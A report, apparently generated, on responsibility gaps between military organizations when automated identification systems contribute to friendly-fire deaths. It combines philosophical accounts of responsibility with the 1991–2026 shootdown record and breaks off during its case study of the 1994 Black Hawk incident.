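# Responsibility gaps between organizations when automated systems contribute to fatal errors: evidence from friendly-fire investigations

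## Background: friendly fire, identification and divided command

Friendly fire is a military force's mistaken attack on its own or allied forces. Older American documents call it fratricide. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026, two days after an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 in the Middle East, the Pentagon announced that it would use the term "incorrect targeting" from then on. Many friendly-fire accidents involve several organizations. One plans the flight, another tracks it and a third operates the weapon, and a computer may classify the target.

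Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, the crew of a US Army Patriot surface-to-air missile battery in Kuwait were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent the radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired and destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had complied with their rules for self-defence. The Tornado crew had kept to the published speed and height for their return, and did not know that their equipment for answering the challenge had a fault.

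When an automated system contributes to a friendly-fire death, someone seems answerable, yet it is hard to find a person or body that meets the usual conditions for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Friendly fire is more common than the roughly 2 percent of casualties that military writers used to estimate. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put it at 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, and at least 12 percent of casualties in those parts of the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam for which good medical records exist. Mistaken identity is often only the last in a series of errors. Among 58 ground accidents in the three earlier wars, the US Army attributed 45 percent to poor coordination and 26 percent to misidentifying the target. These shares may not apply to air defence, which differs from infantry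 and tank fighting, but they are a reason to look at the organizations as well as the person who fired.

### How a crew identifies an aircraft

*Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017), an American manual of air defence doctrine, describes two forms of identification. Positive identification relies on evidence about the aircraft itself, such as a radio reply, a sighting, or a secure position report that matches a radar contact. Procedural identification relies on behaviour, so an aircraft that keeps to its assigned route, height and time counts as friendly, while one that strays may count as hostile unless something else identifies it.

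The main tool for positive identification is identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ground, a ship or another aircraft sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on the target sends back a coded reply. In the American Mark XII system, described by the Office of Technology Assessment, the ordinary challenge is a pair of pulses at 1.03 gigahertz. The interval between the pulses sets the kind of reply, or mode: 3 microseconds for Mode 1, 5 for Mode 2, and 8 for Mode 3, which civilian air traffic control also uses. The transponder replies at 1.09 gigahertz with up to twelve time slots, each holding a pulse or none, which allows 2¹², or 4,096, codes. The interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar beam, so the operator knows which track has replied.

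Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that many aircraft share. All the coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 used it. An enemy who records such a code can copy it, so military aircraft also carry Mode 4, in which the challenge contains up to 32 pulses of encrypted data. A Mode 4 transponder ignores any challenge it cannot validate. Both ends therefore need the current keys, which somebody has to generate, deliver and load. Some Army air defence units in Europe complained to analysts around 1990 that handling the keys was so burdensome that it stifled training. In late 2001 a Pentagon council told the services to strengthen their Mode 4 procedures. The result was the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual common to all four services, which approved it three months before the Tornado was lost.

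A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because silence has many other possible causes. The transponder may have lost power, which is the most likely explanation for the Tornado. The interrogator may lack the right codes; the Patriot battery had a working Mode 4 interrogator but no Mode 1 codes loaded. The aircraft may be neutral. The pilot may also have switched the transponder off. Experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did this in Vietnam on entering enemy airspace, because they feared that a challenge from either side would reveal their position. Investigators cannot always find the cause. In 1994 American fighters shot down two American helicopters after failing to identify them electronically, and GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of Congress,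 reports that a later Air Force analysis could not determine why the pilots had received no response.

A missing transponder reply is also weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when most aircraft in the area are friendly, as they usually are for the side that controls the sky. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 of every 100 aircraft are friendly, that 2 percent of friendly transponders fail to answer, and that enemy aircraft never answer. Among 10,000 aircraft, 198 friendly and 100 enemy aircraft would not answer, so an aircraft that does not answer would be friendly about two times in three.

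The rules of engagement, which state when a unit may fire and on whose authority, determine whether a crew may fire on a silent aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasted ships defending an aircraft carrier with fighters defending a wide area. The ships assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile until it proves otherwise, because a single attacker that gets through could cripple the carrier. The fighters assume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly, because other defenders behind them will get another chance to stop it. A battery that believes a missile is heading for its own radar is in a position much closer to that of the ships, regardless of the balance of forces in the air.

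The other sources of evidence have their own weaknesses:

- A radar track gives position, speed and height, and an operator who sees an aircraft take off from an enemy airfield knows a good deal about it. But once it passes behind a mountain or close to another aircraft, the radar may no longer show which is which.
- A computer can compare the flight profile with stored criteria. The Joint Chiefs of Staff name Patriot and the Navy's Aegis ships among the systems that can identify targets automatically, and warn that this saves time and work at the risk of mistaken identity and friendly fire.
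- Looking is unreliable at fighter speeds. Each of the two pilots in 1994 made a single pass, at a speed, height and distance from which he was unlikely to see the helicopters' markings.
- The air tasking order, a daily schedule, lists each flight with its times and IFF codes. It helps only if the entry is specific. For the helicopters of 1994 it gave "as required" in place of flying times.
- A data link, such as the network known as Link 16, lets ships, aircraft and batteries share one picture of the tracks around them. In a large battle the traffic can saturate the network and delay an identification, and some units may not be on it at all. In March 2003 the Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

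The person who fires has to rely on others for most of the evidence used to identify a target, including the schedule, the codes, the keys and the shared picture.

### Who commands what

An American joint force draws its units from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. The joint commander usually groups them under component commanders for land, sea and air, each with a staff and a headquarters. A unit can therefore belong to one service and take direction from an officer of another. The terms "operational control" and "tactical control" describe how much direction that officer may give. GAO defined operational control as the authority to command forces, assign their tasks and designate their objectives. Tactical control is narrower and covers the detailed, usually local direction of movements within a mission the unit already has.

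The distinction sounds like paperwork, but it decides whose orders a crew reads. Over northern Iraq in 1994, the air component had operational control of the fighters and of the AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracks, identifies and directs others. Over the Army's helicopters it had only tactical control. In 2003 an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's batteries. (Operational command, in allied usage, is somewhat broader than operational control.)

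American planners already knew about the Patriot's divided command in 1993, when the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the missiles belonged to the Army but the Air Force typically set their rules of engagement in joint operations. The Air Force wanted positive evidence that an aircraft was an enemy before a battery fired on it. The batteries could not produce that evidence themselves and had to wait for higher headquarters to send it.

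The 2017 doctrine keeps much of this arrangement. Army batteries normally work "in direct support" of the air commander, who sets the general direction and priorities, while the supporting commander normally chooses the tactics, procedures and communications. Managing the airspace does not give an officer command over any aircraft. The authorities to identify a track, prepare an attack and fire are separate, and different headquarters may hold them. An Army liaison officer is supposed to sit in the regional air defence post and connect it by voice and data to the batteries. Under all these arrangements, every unit commander keeps the right to fire in self-defence, which the Patriot crew used.

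For a single flight, the arrangement looks roughly like this:

> Air operations centre schedules the flight → *route, times, IFF codes* → AWACS or ground radar post tracks and labels it → *data link or voice* → Army missile battery decides whether to fire

Each arrow is a handoff, a point where information, control, equipment or a duty passes from one organization or unit to another. The centre may have published the right codes, and the radar post may have the right label on its screen, but the battery may have received neither. If the battery then fires, it may have done everything its own orders require with the evidence it has, and each of the others can correctly say that it did not fire.

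### Cause, duty, liability and blame

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things, and arguments about these accidents often slide from one to another.

In this report, a person or thing causes a harm if it makes a difference to whether the harm happens. A failed power supply or a badly drawn air route can be a cause in this sense. The Royal Air Force board that investigated the loss of the Tornado called such conditions contributory factors, meaning that they made the accident more likely, and naming them implied no finding of fault.

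A duty is something that an order, a post or a law requires of a person or body. People can cause a death without breaching a duty, as the Patriot crew apparently did, or breach a duty without much effect on the outcome. The airspace rules in 1994 required fighter pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the air component's representative aboard the AWACS, but the two pilots did not. The accident board left this failure to report out of its findings because the representative already knew about the intercept and had not stepped in. GAO reasonably counted that as a deficiency in the board's report, since the rule existed to slow an encounter down and give headquarters time to check.

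Legal liability depends on the body of law being applied. A criminal court decides whether someone committed an offence, and a civil court decides whether someone owes compensation. Either may find no liability even where the cause and the duty are clear. Blame is a looser judgement that someone acted badly and deserves censure, and an organization can act on it without a court. After the 1994 shootdown, only one officer, a member of the AWACS crew, was tried by court-martial, and he was acquitted. The fighter pilots never stood trial, but they received letters of reprimand, and the Air Force's chief of staff later barred them from aviation service for three years.

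### What each kind of investigation is for

The purpose of an investigation shapes what it finds. An Air Force safety investigation looks for causes to help prevent the next accident. Often only the people involved know what happened, so investigators promise witnesses confidentiality and keep their testimony within the safety community. Witnesses can then speak more candidly, but families, courts and other services may never see the evidence.

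An aircraft accident board preserves evidence for claims, lawsuits and disciplinary action, and publishes an account of the facts. Witnesses know that their testimony may later be used against them. A criminal inquiry, which for American forces falls under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, has a narrower purpose, to determine whether a named person committed an offence.

After the 1994 accident, the task force commander first appointed a safety investigator. On the same day, the Secretary of Defense ordered an accident investigation because it would disclose more to the public, and the safety investigation stopped. The accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses and reported within 42 days. Commanders then opened inquiries under military law into 14 officers. When GAO reviewed the process for Congress, the Defense Department refused to let it interview the officers who had run those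 inquiries. As a result, the reasoning behind the disciplinary decisions is much harder to check than the facts of the accident.

When two countries are involved, each investigates its own side. The British board in 2003 worked in parallel with the US Army and had access to American witness statements, but it could not order changes to an American missile system. It recommended that British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

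### The incidents

Three episodes have left enough of an official record to follow the handoffs:

- On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard.
- In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down the British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all.
- In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both of its crew survived, as Frank noted in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (2026).

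There have been other friendly-fire incidents since. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and the investigation of the F-16 lost that December had only begun when Toropin wrote about it.

The automation in the three older episodes was rule-based: people had written the conditions under which a transponder replied or a computer labelled a track. None of it used machine learning, in which software derives its decision rule from data. This made one part of the investigators' work easier. For example, the British board could compare the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which covered the many types available worldwide, with the known threat from Iraq. It concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter.

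## What counts as a responsibility gap

Philosophers say a responsibility gap exists only if no person or body would meet the conditions for responsibility even once all the facts were known, so whether a harm leaves a gap depends on what those conditions are. A harm can go unpunished without leaving a gap. Investigators may have failed to find the person at fault, or a court may have acquitted for lack of evidence, and someone may still have been responsible.

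The philosophers Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, give three conditions for holding a person responsible for a harm. The person must have agency, meaning the ability to act intentionally, to plan and to tell right from wrong. The person's conduct must be causally relevant to the harm. The person must also have had a reasonable alternative that avoided contributing to the harm, so a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking his life is not responsible for it. When several people's actions combine to produce an outcome and none of those people meets all three conditions, Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void.

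Two of these conditions are easier to meet than they look. An act is causally relevant if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened without it. The alternative only has to have made it less likely that the person's own act would be among the causes, even if taking it would not have saved anyone.

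An invented accident is useful for testing these ideas because the facts of real ones are disputed. An air force operations centre changes the day's identification code and sends the new one to an army headquarters. A duty officer there reads the message but does not forward it, because that is not on the officer's list of tasks. That night an army missile battery challenges an allied aircraft. The battery's computer still has the old code, so it labels the aircraft hostile when the reply does not match. The crew fires, as its orders allow, and the pilot dies. The centre sent the code, the duty officer followed the list, the crew followed its orders and the computer worked as its makers had specified.

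### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that officials are still personally responsible for what they cause, unless they have a good excuse. He thought it equally distorting to place all responsibility on the person at the top or to spread it across the whole collective.

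Most of the argument is then about excuses. Officials often say, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that whoever accepts this excuse from one person has to accept it from all the others, until nobody is responsible. In the invented case, the duty officer might point out that the crew had stopped loading new codes at night anyway. The crew might answer that no new code ever reached them. Each excuse relies on the other party's failure, and neither should succeed.

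Ignorance is a better excuse, unless it was deliberate or negligent. It does not excuse a senior official who failed to foresee a particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable. An army commander who has never asked what happens to messages that arrive at night has a weak excuse when one goes missing.

Thompson also advises investigators to describe the outcome narrowly. They may not find anyone who caused "the environmental harm" from the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but they have a better chance of finding who left out the usual safety precautions on the well. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticizes the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks for describing failures broadly. The commission had decided not to blame individuals, and it wrote of information that "was not shared" and analysis that "was not pooled". Readers cannot tell from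 these phrases which office should have sent what to whom, and that is the main thing they need to know after a failed handoff.

Thompson concedes that this approach is limited, because the harm an organization does is often out of proportion to anything its members did individually. The people who knew about a defective arrangement may not have been the ones with the power to change it. He proposes naming overseers in advance and holding them answerable for monitoring the structure and correcting it. They would need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine. Handoffs between organizations make oversight harder still, because an overseer inside the army would know how its headquarters treats messages but could not give orders to the air force. The overseer would need a post above both.

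Braham and van Hees call a procedure complete if it never produces a void, and uniform if everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features. They prove that any procedure with both properties has a dictator, a single person who can force any possible outcome regardless of what the others do. Without a dictator, rules can eliminate voids only by allowing fragmentation, in which different people answer for different features of what happened. For instance, the duty officer might answer for the battery's having an old code, and the crew for firing without a second check. The theorem implies that some combination of choices would lead to a void or fragmentation, not that every accident will. It covers only the responsibility of individuals, not that of groups.

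Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, and that seems right when people have died, but they admit that fragmentation is opaque. Someone has to weigh one feature against another, and anyone who wants to escape blame can contest the weights.

They also describe a void that arises from honest error, when each person holds a false but justified belief and, given that belief, has no better course of action. They once thought such cases too peculiar to worry about, but now say that this argument holds only for committees, and air defence works very differently from a committee. If the Patriot crew of 2003 were justified in believing that they were under attack, and the Tornado crew in believing that their transponder worked, neither crew was responsible for the deaths. But this void covers only the people in the aircraft and the battery. Other people decided which criteria the computer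 used and which equipment the battery had that night, and their beliefs may have been less justified. Whether an inquiry finds a void therefore depends partly on how many people it looks at.

### Machines that nobody controls

The phrase "responsibility gap" probably comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), where it describes a problem with machines. On this view, a person is responsible only if she has control, meaning that she knows the relevant facts, decides freely and has alternatives. An operating manual transfers control of an ordinary machine from the maker to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the consequences unless the machine departs from its specification, in which case the maker is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible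 if the candle explodes.

Machine learning upsets this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that chooses its route using stored images of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how difficult each stretch was to cross. The rover drives into a hole, although the operator did not command it to. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. The programmer also could not have found the mistake by reading the code beforehand, because a neural network holds no list of what it has learned and people can only test how it behaves. A system that keeps learning by trial and error will also make errors as a normal part of its operation.

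This argument does not cover the rule-based software in the three older shootdowns, because engineers could inspect and correct it, and Matthias holds the programmer responsible for errors in such programs. But he also mentions that people can lose control of a machine that does not learn, because they cannot supervise one that has better information than they do or works too fast for them, and the Patriot crew were in something like that position.

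His scheme has one maker, one operator and one manual, which is too simple to describe a handoff. In the invented case the computer did what its manual specified, so under his scheme the crew would be responsible for the death. But the labels could be right only if the codes were current, and the codes came from a different organization, so the crew had taken over control of the machine without controlling the data that went into it.

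Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He believes we owe this to the enemy as a minimal form of respect, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible for the deaths and the reasons for them. He imagines an aircraft run by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that none of the candidates for blame, who are the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, can properly be held responsible. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

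His case differs somewhat from a friendly-fire accident, because he stipulates that the bombing "was not a mistake". He accepts that ordinary accidents in war sometimes leave nobody who could justly be held responsible, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes this the typical result. A single shootdown cannot show that a weapon is of this kind, though a long series of them might.

Sparrow expected that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for some time. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish gives a reason to doubt this. She studied several well-known accidents with automated systems, and their press coverage, and found that a person may be held responsible despite having had limited control over what the system did. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that a moral crumple zone protects the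 technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, while a car's protects the driver.

Blaming the operator is sometimes right, however, and Elish's term fits only where the operator had little control. A fighter pilot who fires after one fast pass has a good deal of control over that decision, whatever others failed to tell him. The more worrying possibility is that wrongly blaming the operator hides the failure to blame others who were responsible. Once the crew has been punished, investigators have less reason to ask who designed the handoff.

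Philosophers writing after Matthias divide the gap into four, which helps to keep such problems apart:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain what they and the machine did, or why.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get such an explanation from the officials who owe it to them.
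- An active responsibility gap exists beforehand, when people who design or use a system do not recognize their duties or are unable to carry them out.

One of these gaps can occur without the others. The Defense Department's refusal to let GAO question the officers behind the 1994 disciplinary decisions left a gap in public accountability, even if those officers judged every case correctly. The duty officer's list did not mention codes, and this gap in active responsibility would have existed even if no aircraft had come near the battery.

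### The case against gaps

Several philosophers think that the gap is an illusion or at least much smaller than it seems. Himmelreich (2019) disputes the premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. An officer who cannot predict which target a weapon will choose can still decide whether to release it. Himmelreich also argues more generally that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, sees a practical danger in believing that the gap is real. Filler thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use these systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement.

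This reply is strong when one officer commands the whole operation, but the invented case has two commanders. The air commander could have insisted that the army confirm receipt of each new code, and the army commander could have told the batteries to hold their fire. Both had control, but the air commander did not know that the message had stopped at headquarters, and the army commander did not know that the code had changed. A joint commander would have had authority over both, but would have been even further from the message. There may be no such officer when the forces belong to different countries. Himmelreich's argument therefore needs Thompson's point about negligent ignorance, and it works only if the commanders should have known that such messages go astray.

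Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible and propose deciding beforehand who it will be. A person of sufficiently high standing would sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. The families of those killed would then know who was responsible. But a general can sensibly sign only for machines under his own command, so an army general would answer for an error that also involved the air force. The proposal is also open to Thompson's objection that leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that the search for the people who made the mistakes often stops early.

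Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates the gap, arguing that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can accommodate new kinds of machine. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, similarly trace much of the dispute to older disagreements about responsibility, especially about the significance of attitudes such as resentment. The invented case supports them on the cause of the problem, because the same message would go missing, with the same result, if a soldier checking codes against a paper list replaced the computer. This does not show that someone was responsible, since organizations can produce a gap without computers.

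Kiener (2025) sees an abundance of responsible people where others see none. That fits most handoffs fairly well. The centre's staff, the duty officer, whoever wrote the list and the crew all contributed to the pilot's death, and most of them could have acted differently. But responsibility can be abundant and still be fragmented. If each person answers for a different part of the failure, each organization can truthfully point to the others' parts, and the dispute shifts from who was responsible to how responsible each was.

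The remaining reply is that organizations themselves can be responsible. An army has procedures for making decisions and carrying them out, and it is far better able than any duty officer to pay compensation and make reforms. Thompson accepts fining or condemning organizations but objects to stopping there, because then either all the members are equally to blame or all are excused, and individuals will have to carry out the reforms anyway. When two organizations are involved, each also has its own defence. The air force can argue that it sent the code, and the army can argue that it never agreed to forward it. A defence ministry with authority over both can reasonably be held responsible for the link between them, but a coalition has two ministries and perhaps no standing body with authority over the link.

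Together, these replies suggest that it is rare for nobody to meet the conditions for responsibility. They do much less to resolve the more common problem, in which many people meet the conditions for part of the failure but disagree about how large each part is.

### How much each failure counts

Organizations under investigation sometimes argue as if responsibility were a fixed sum, so that every failure by somebody else leaves less for them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, two computer scientists, define a measure that shows what is wrong with this. Take an act that was a cause of some outcome. Count the smallest number of other things, k, that one would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. The act's degree of responsibility is

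> 1/(k + 1)

and anything that was not a cause scores 0.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any of the winner's six voters could have reversed the result by voting the other way. No other change is necessary, so k is 0 and each of the six scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to change sides before one person's vote becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

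Now suppose that the invented case had five safeguards. The centre could have asked for a receipt, the duty officer could have forwarded the code, and the crew could have checked its codes at the start of the shift. A radar post could have telephoned about the friendly track. The crew could also have compared the aircraft's path with the published return routes. All five failed, and any one of them would have saved the aircraft. Write F₁ to F₅ for the failures, each equal to 1 if the safeguard failed and 0 if it worked, and L for the loss of the aircraft:

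> L = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × F₄ × F₅

Changing any single F from 1 to 0 makes L equal to 0. No other change is needed, so k is 0 for every failure and each failure scores 1. The scores add up to 5 rather than 1 because they are not shares of a total. If a sixth safeguard had also failed, it would score 1 and the other scores would not change.

| Situation | k | Score of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five safeguards fail; any one would have saved the aircraft | 0 | 1 | 5 |
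| A candidate wins a vote 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| A candidate wins a vote 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Five safeguards all work; any one would have been enough | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |
| One safeguard needs two parties to act, and neither does | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Adding safeguards, then, does not by itself reduce anyone's causal responsibility for a disaster, but it does reduce the credit each safeguard gets for an ordinary safe day. When all five work, the aircraft's survival would depend on any particular one only if the other four failed, so each scores only 1/5. The people who run a check can see every day that it makes no difference, and they may be right until the other four safeguards all fail.

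Responsibility for a disaster does get diluted when a single safeguard needs several parties to act. In the earlier example, the duty officer did not forward the code and the crew no longer loaded codes at night. If a new code had been the only thing that could have saved the aircraft, neither party could have prevented the loss alone. Each failure becomes decisive only if the other is corrected, so each party scores 1/2. If three steps were necessary and all were omitted, each would score 1/3. A long chain of handoffs therefore lowers every participant's score, whereas a series of independent checks does not.

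Some evidence suggests that people judge roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which members of a group played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility to individuals better than a simple test of whether the result would have changed without them. Judgements about a counting game may not carry over to fatal accidents.

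The score does not depend on what a person knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear given their beliefs before acting. In their example, only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The person with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

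The difference between blame and responsibility is large for safeguards. Suppose the duty officer believes that each of the other four has a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the rest. Failing to forward the code will then cause a loss only if all four fail, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The officer's degree of blame is 1/10,000, although the degree of responsibility after the accident is 1. But safeguards in a military network often depend on the same radio link or the same schedule. If one fault disables all four on one night in fifty, the degree of blame is at least 1/50, which is 200 times as high. The officer's blame therefore depends heavily on whether they should have known about the shared fault. Chockler and Halpern note that lawyers argue over whether to judge people by what they knew or by what they ought to have known.

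Neither quantity depends on duty or authority. A mechanic at the battery who happened to hear about the new code and said nothing would score 1, the same as the duty officer. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, since people tend to pick out abnormal events as causes. Thompson similarly argues that a breach of duty can make an official's failure one of the most important causes, even if other people contributed more. Applying either idea requires knowing what each person was supposed to do.

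### Three questions for each case

The measure can show which failures were decisive. Whether anyone was answerable for them depends on three further questions:

- Who had the duty to prevent this mistake?
- Who had the information that would have revealed it?
- Who had the authority to stop the attack?

In the invented case, the centre and the duty officer had the information, the crew and its commanders had the authority, and nobody had orders to get new codes to the batteries. Information, authority and duty can be divided quite differently in an accident that looks similar. In the 1994 accident, the air component's representative aboard the AWACS already knew about the intercept, so the argument there is more about duty and authority than about missing information.

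If one person had all three, that person failed, even if others did too. If the three were split between organizations, someone above those organizations may have had a duty to bring the three together, and the same questions apply to that person, including what he or she should have known. A responsibility gap in the strict sense remains only if nobody at any level had all three or should have had them.

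## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown: information that stopped between services

Operation Provide Comfort began in April 1991, after the Iraqi army put down a Kurdish revolt and hundreds of thousands of Kurds fled their homes. The United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel. Inside this no-fly zone they set up a smaller security zone that Iraqi troops could not enter. By April 1994 coalition crews had flown more than 50,000 hours over 1,000 days without a major accident.

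A combined task force at Incirlik air base in Turkey ran the operation, and its air component directed the fighters and the AWACS. An Army headquarters, the Military Coordination Center, worked from Zakhu, just inside Iraq, and a detachment of Black Hawk helicopters carried its staff. Most of the helicopters' flights went no further than Zakhu, but on 14 April two Black Hawks were taking the centre's new commander to meet United Nations and Kurdish representatives in Irbil and Salah ad Din, well beyond the security zone. *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, by Eflein, an Air Force lawyer, lists those killed in the shootdown as 15 Americans, five Kurds, three Turkish officers, two British officers and one French officer.

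### A flight missing from the schedule

The task force's July 1991 plan made the ground component commander responsible for fitting helicopter flights into the fighters' timetable. Two months later most of the ground troops left, the commander's post disappeared, and nobody updated the plan. On paper, the duty seems to have passed to the task force's operations officer, a colonel, but he did not know he had it. He later acknowledged that he knew of no way to tell the air component about a helicopter flight beyond the security zone.

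The Black Hawk crews filed a flight plan for 14 April on the proper forms, but it omitted their route and times beyond Zakhu. Details of the flight reached the joint operations centre too late for the daily staff meetings. The centre passed nothing to the air component's schedulers, the mission director on the ground or the air component's officer aboard the AWACS. The air tasking order therefore carried its usual entry for the helicopters, "as required". The fighter pilots worked from a flow sheet, a summary of the order that they wore on the knee. Whoever prepared the sheet left out even that entry because it contained nothing the pilots could use.

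One F-16 squadron did have the helicopter schedules. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, explains that the squadron's leader had made a special effort to get them because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet a Black Hawk. The F-15s did not fly low, and their squadron leader made no similar effort. The lead F-15 pilot, however, testified that an intelligence officer had asked several times for the flight plans of friendly aircraft, including helicopters, and had never received an answer.

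The F-15 pilots also had reason to expect no other aircraft in the zone. The airspace control order, which set the rules for all the operation's aircrews, allowed no aircraft in until fighters had swept the zone with their radars. The helicopters had been flying to Zakhu ahead of the sweep for years, and the Army crews believed that the rule did not apply to them. Leveson and colleagues describe this as an official exception, but the task force commander's testimony is vaguer. He said he had told the helicopter crews not to fly without AWACS coverage but had not addressed fighter coverage. Nobody told the F-15 pilots that helicopters flew in before the sweep.

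### The wrong code and the wrong frequency

The helicopters left Diyarbakir, Turkey, at 0522 and reported at 0612 that they were crossing into Iraq. They landed at Zakhu six minutes later and took off again at 0654. (The times in Eflein's account appear to be Greenwich Mean Time.)

Coalition aircraft crossing the border into the zone had to change their Mode 1 code, from 42 to 52 that day, and switch from the en-route radio frequency to the zone's frequency. The Black Hawk crews did neither. Other pilots from the detachment told GAO that they routinely used the outside code inside the zone and that no one had advised them that this was incorrect. The senior director aboard the AWACS, who supervised its controllers, did not know whether helicopters had to change codes.

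Changing frequency would probably not have let the helicopter crews talk to the fighters. The F-15s used anti-jamming radios, which one of the two Black Hawks lacked, so the fighter pilots would have had to turn the anti-jamming mode off. The airspace control order required them to do this for several types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was not listed. The task force commander testified that his staff had presented the en-route frequency to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters did not have the newer radios. That frequency kept the helicopters in touch with an AWACS controller, but it could protect them from the fighters only if the controller passed on what he heard.

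### Two controllers aboard the AWACS

An en-route controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and a zone controller handled those inside it. They transferred fighters to each other at the border, but the en-route controller normally kept the helicopters. Leveson and colleagues think this habit developed because the helicopters spent so little time in the zone that transferring them twice seemed a waste of effort. No written procedure covered the matter.

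When the Black Hawks left Zakhu, their crews gave their destination by its code word, Lima. The en-route controller did not know which town that was and did not look it up. He assumed the helicopters would stay near the border. They soon flew into the mountains, and their radar and IFF returns faded. The computer kept moving their track across the screen at its last known speed and heading, but without the letter H that marked it as a helicopter.

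The surveillance officer noticed that the H was not attached to any track and put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about it. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds. He later gave two reasons for dropping the H, which was the last visible reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone. The crew assumed that the helicopters had landed, and they did not want to show a position they could not confirm, because a data link was sending the AWACS picture to commanders on the ground.

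This crew was badly prepared for an unusual flight. Its members had arrived three days earlier and were flying their first mission together. The mission crew commander had flown once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. The zone controller, a second lieutenant, had never flown an operational mission. The crew had done one simulator session instead of the required two, and the session's material did not list Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft. The task force knew that new crews needed help, so it put experienced instructors aboard for their first flight. That morning one instructor was taking a break in the galley and the other was reading and napping in the rest area.

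### The last eight minutes

The two F-15s entered the zone at 0720, more than an hour after the Black Hawks. The board later replayed the magnetic tape from the AWACS, which makes it possible to set the returns on its consoles beside the pilots' accounts. Counting back from the first missile, at about 0730, gives roughly this sequence:

| Time | The fighters | The AWACS consoles |
|---|---|---|
| 0722 | Radar contact, low and slow. No Mode 1 reply. A friendly Mode 4 reply lasts about a second | No radar or IFF contact |
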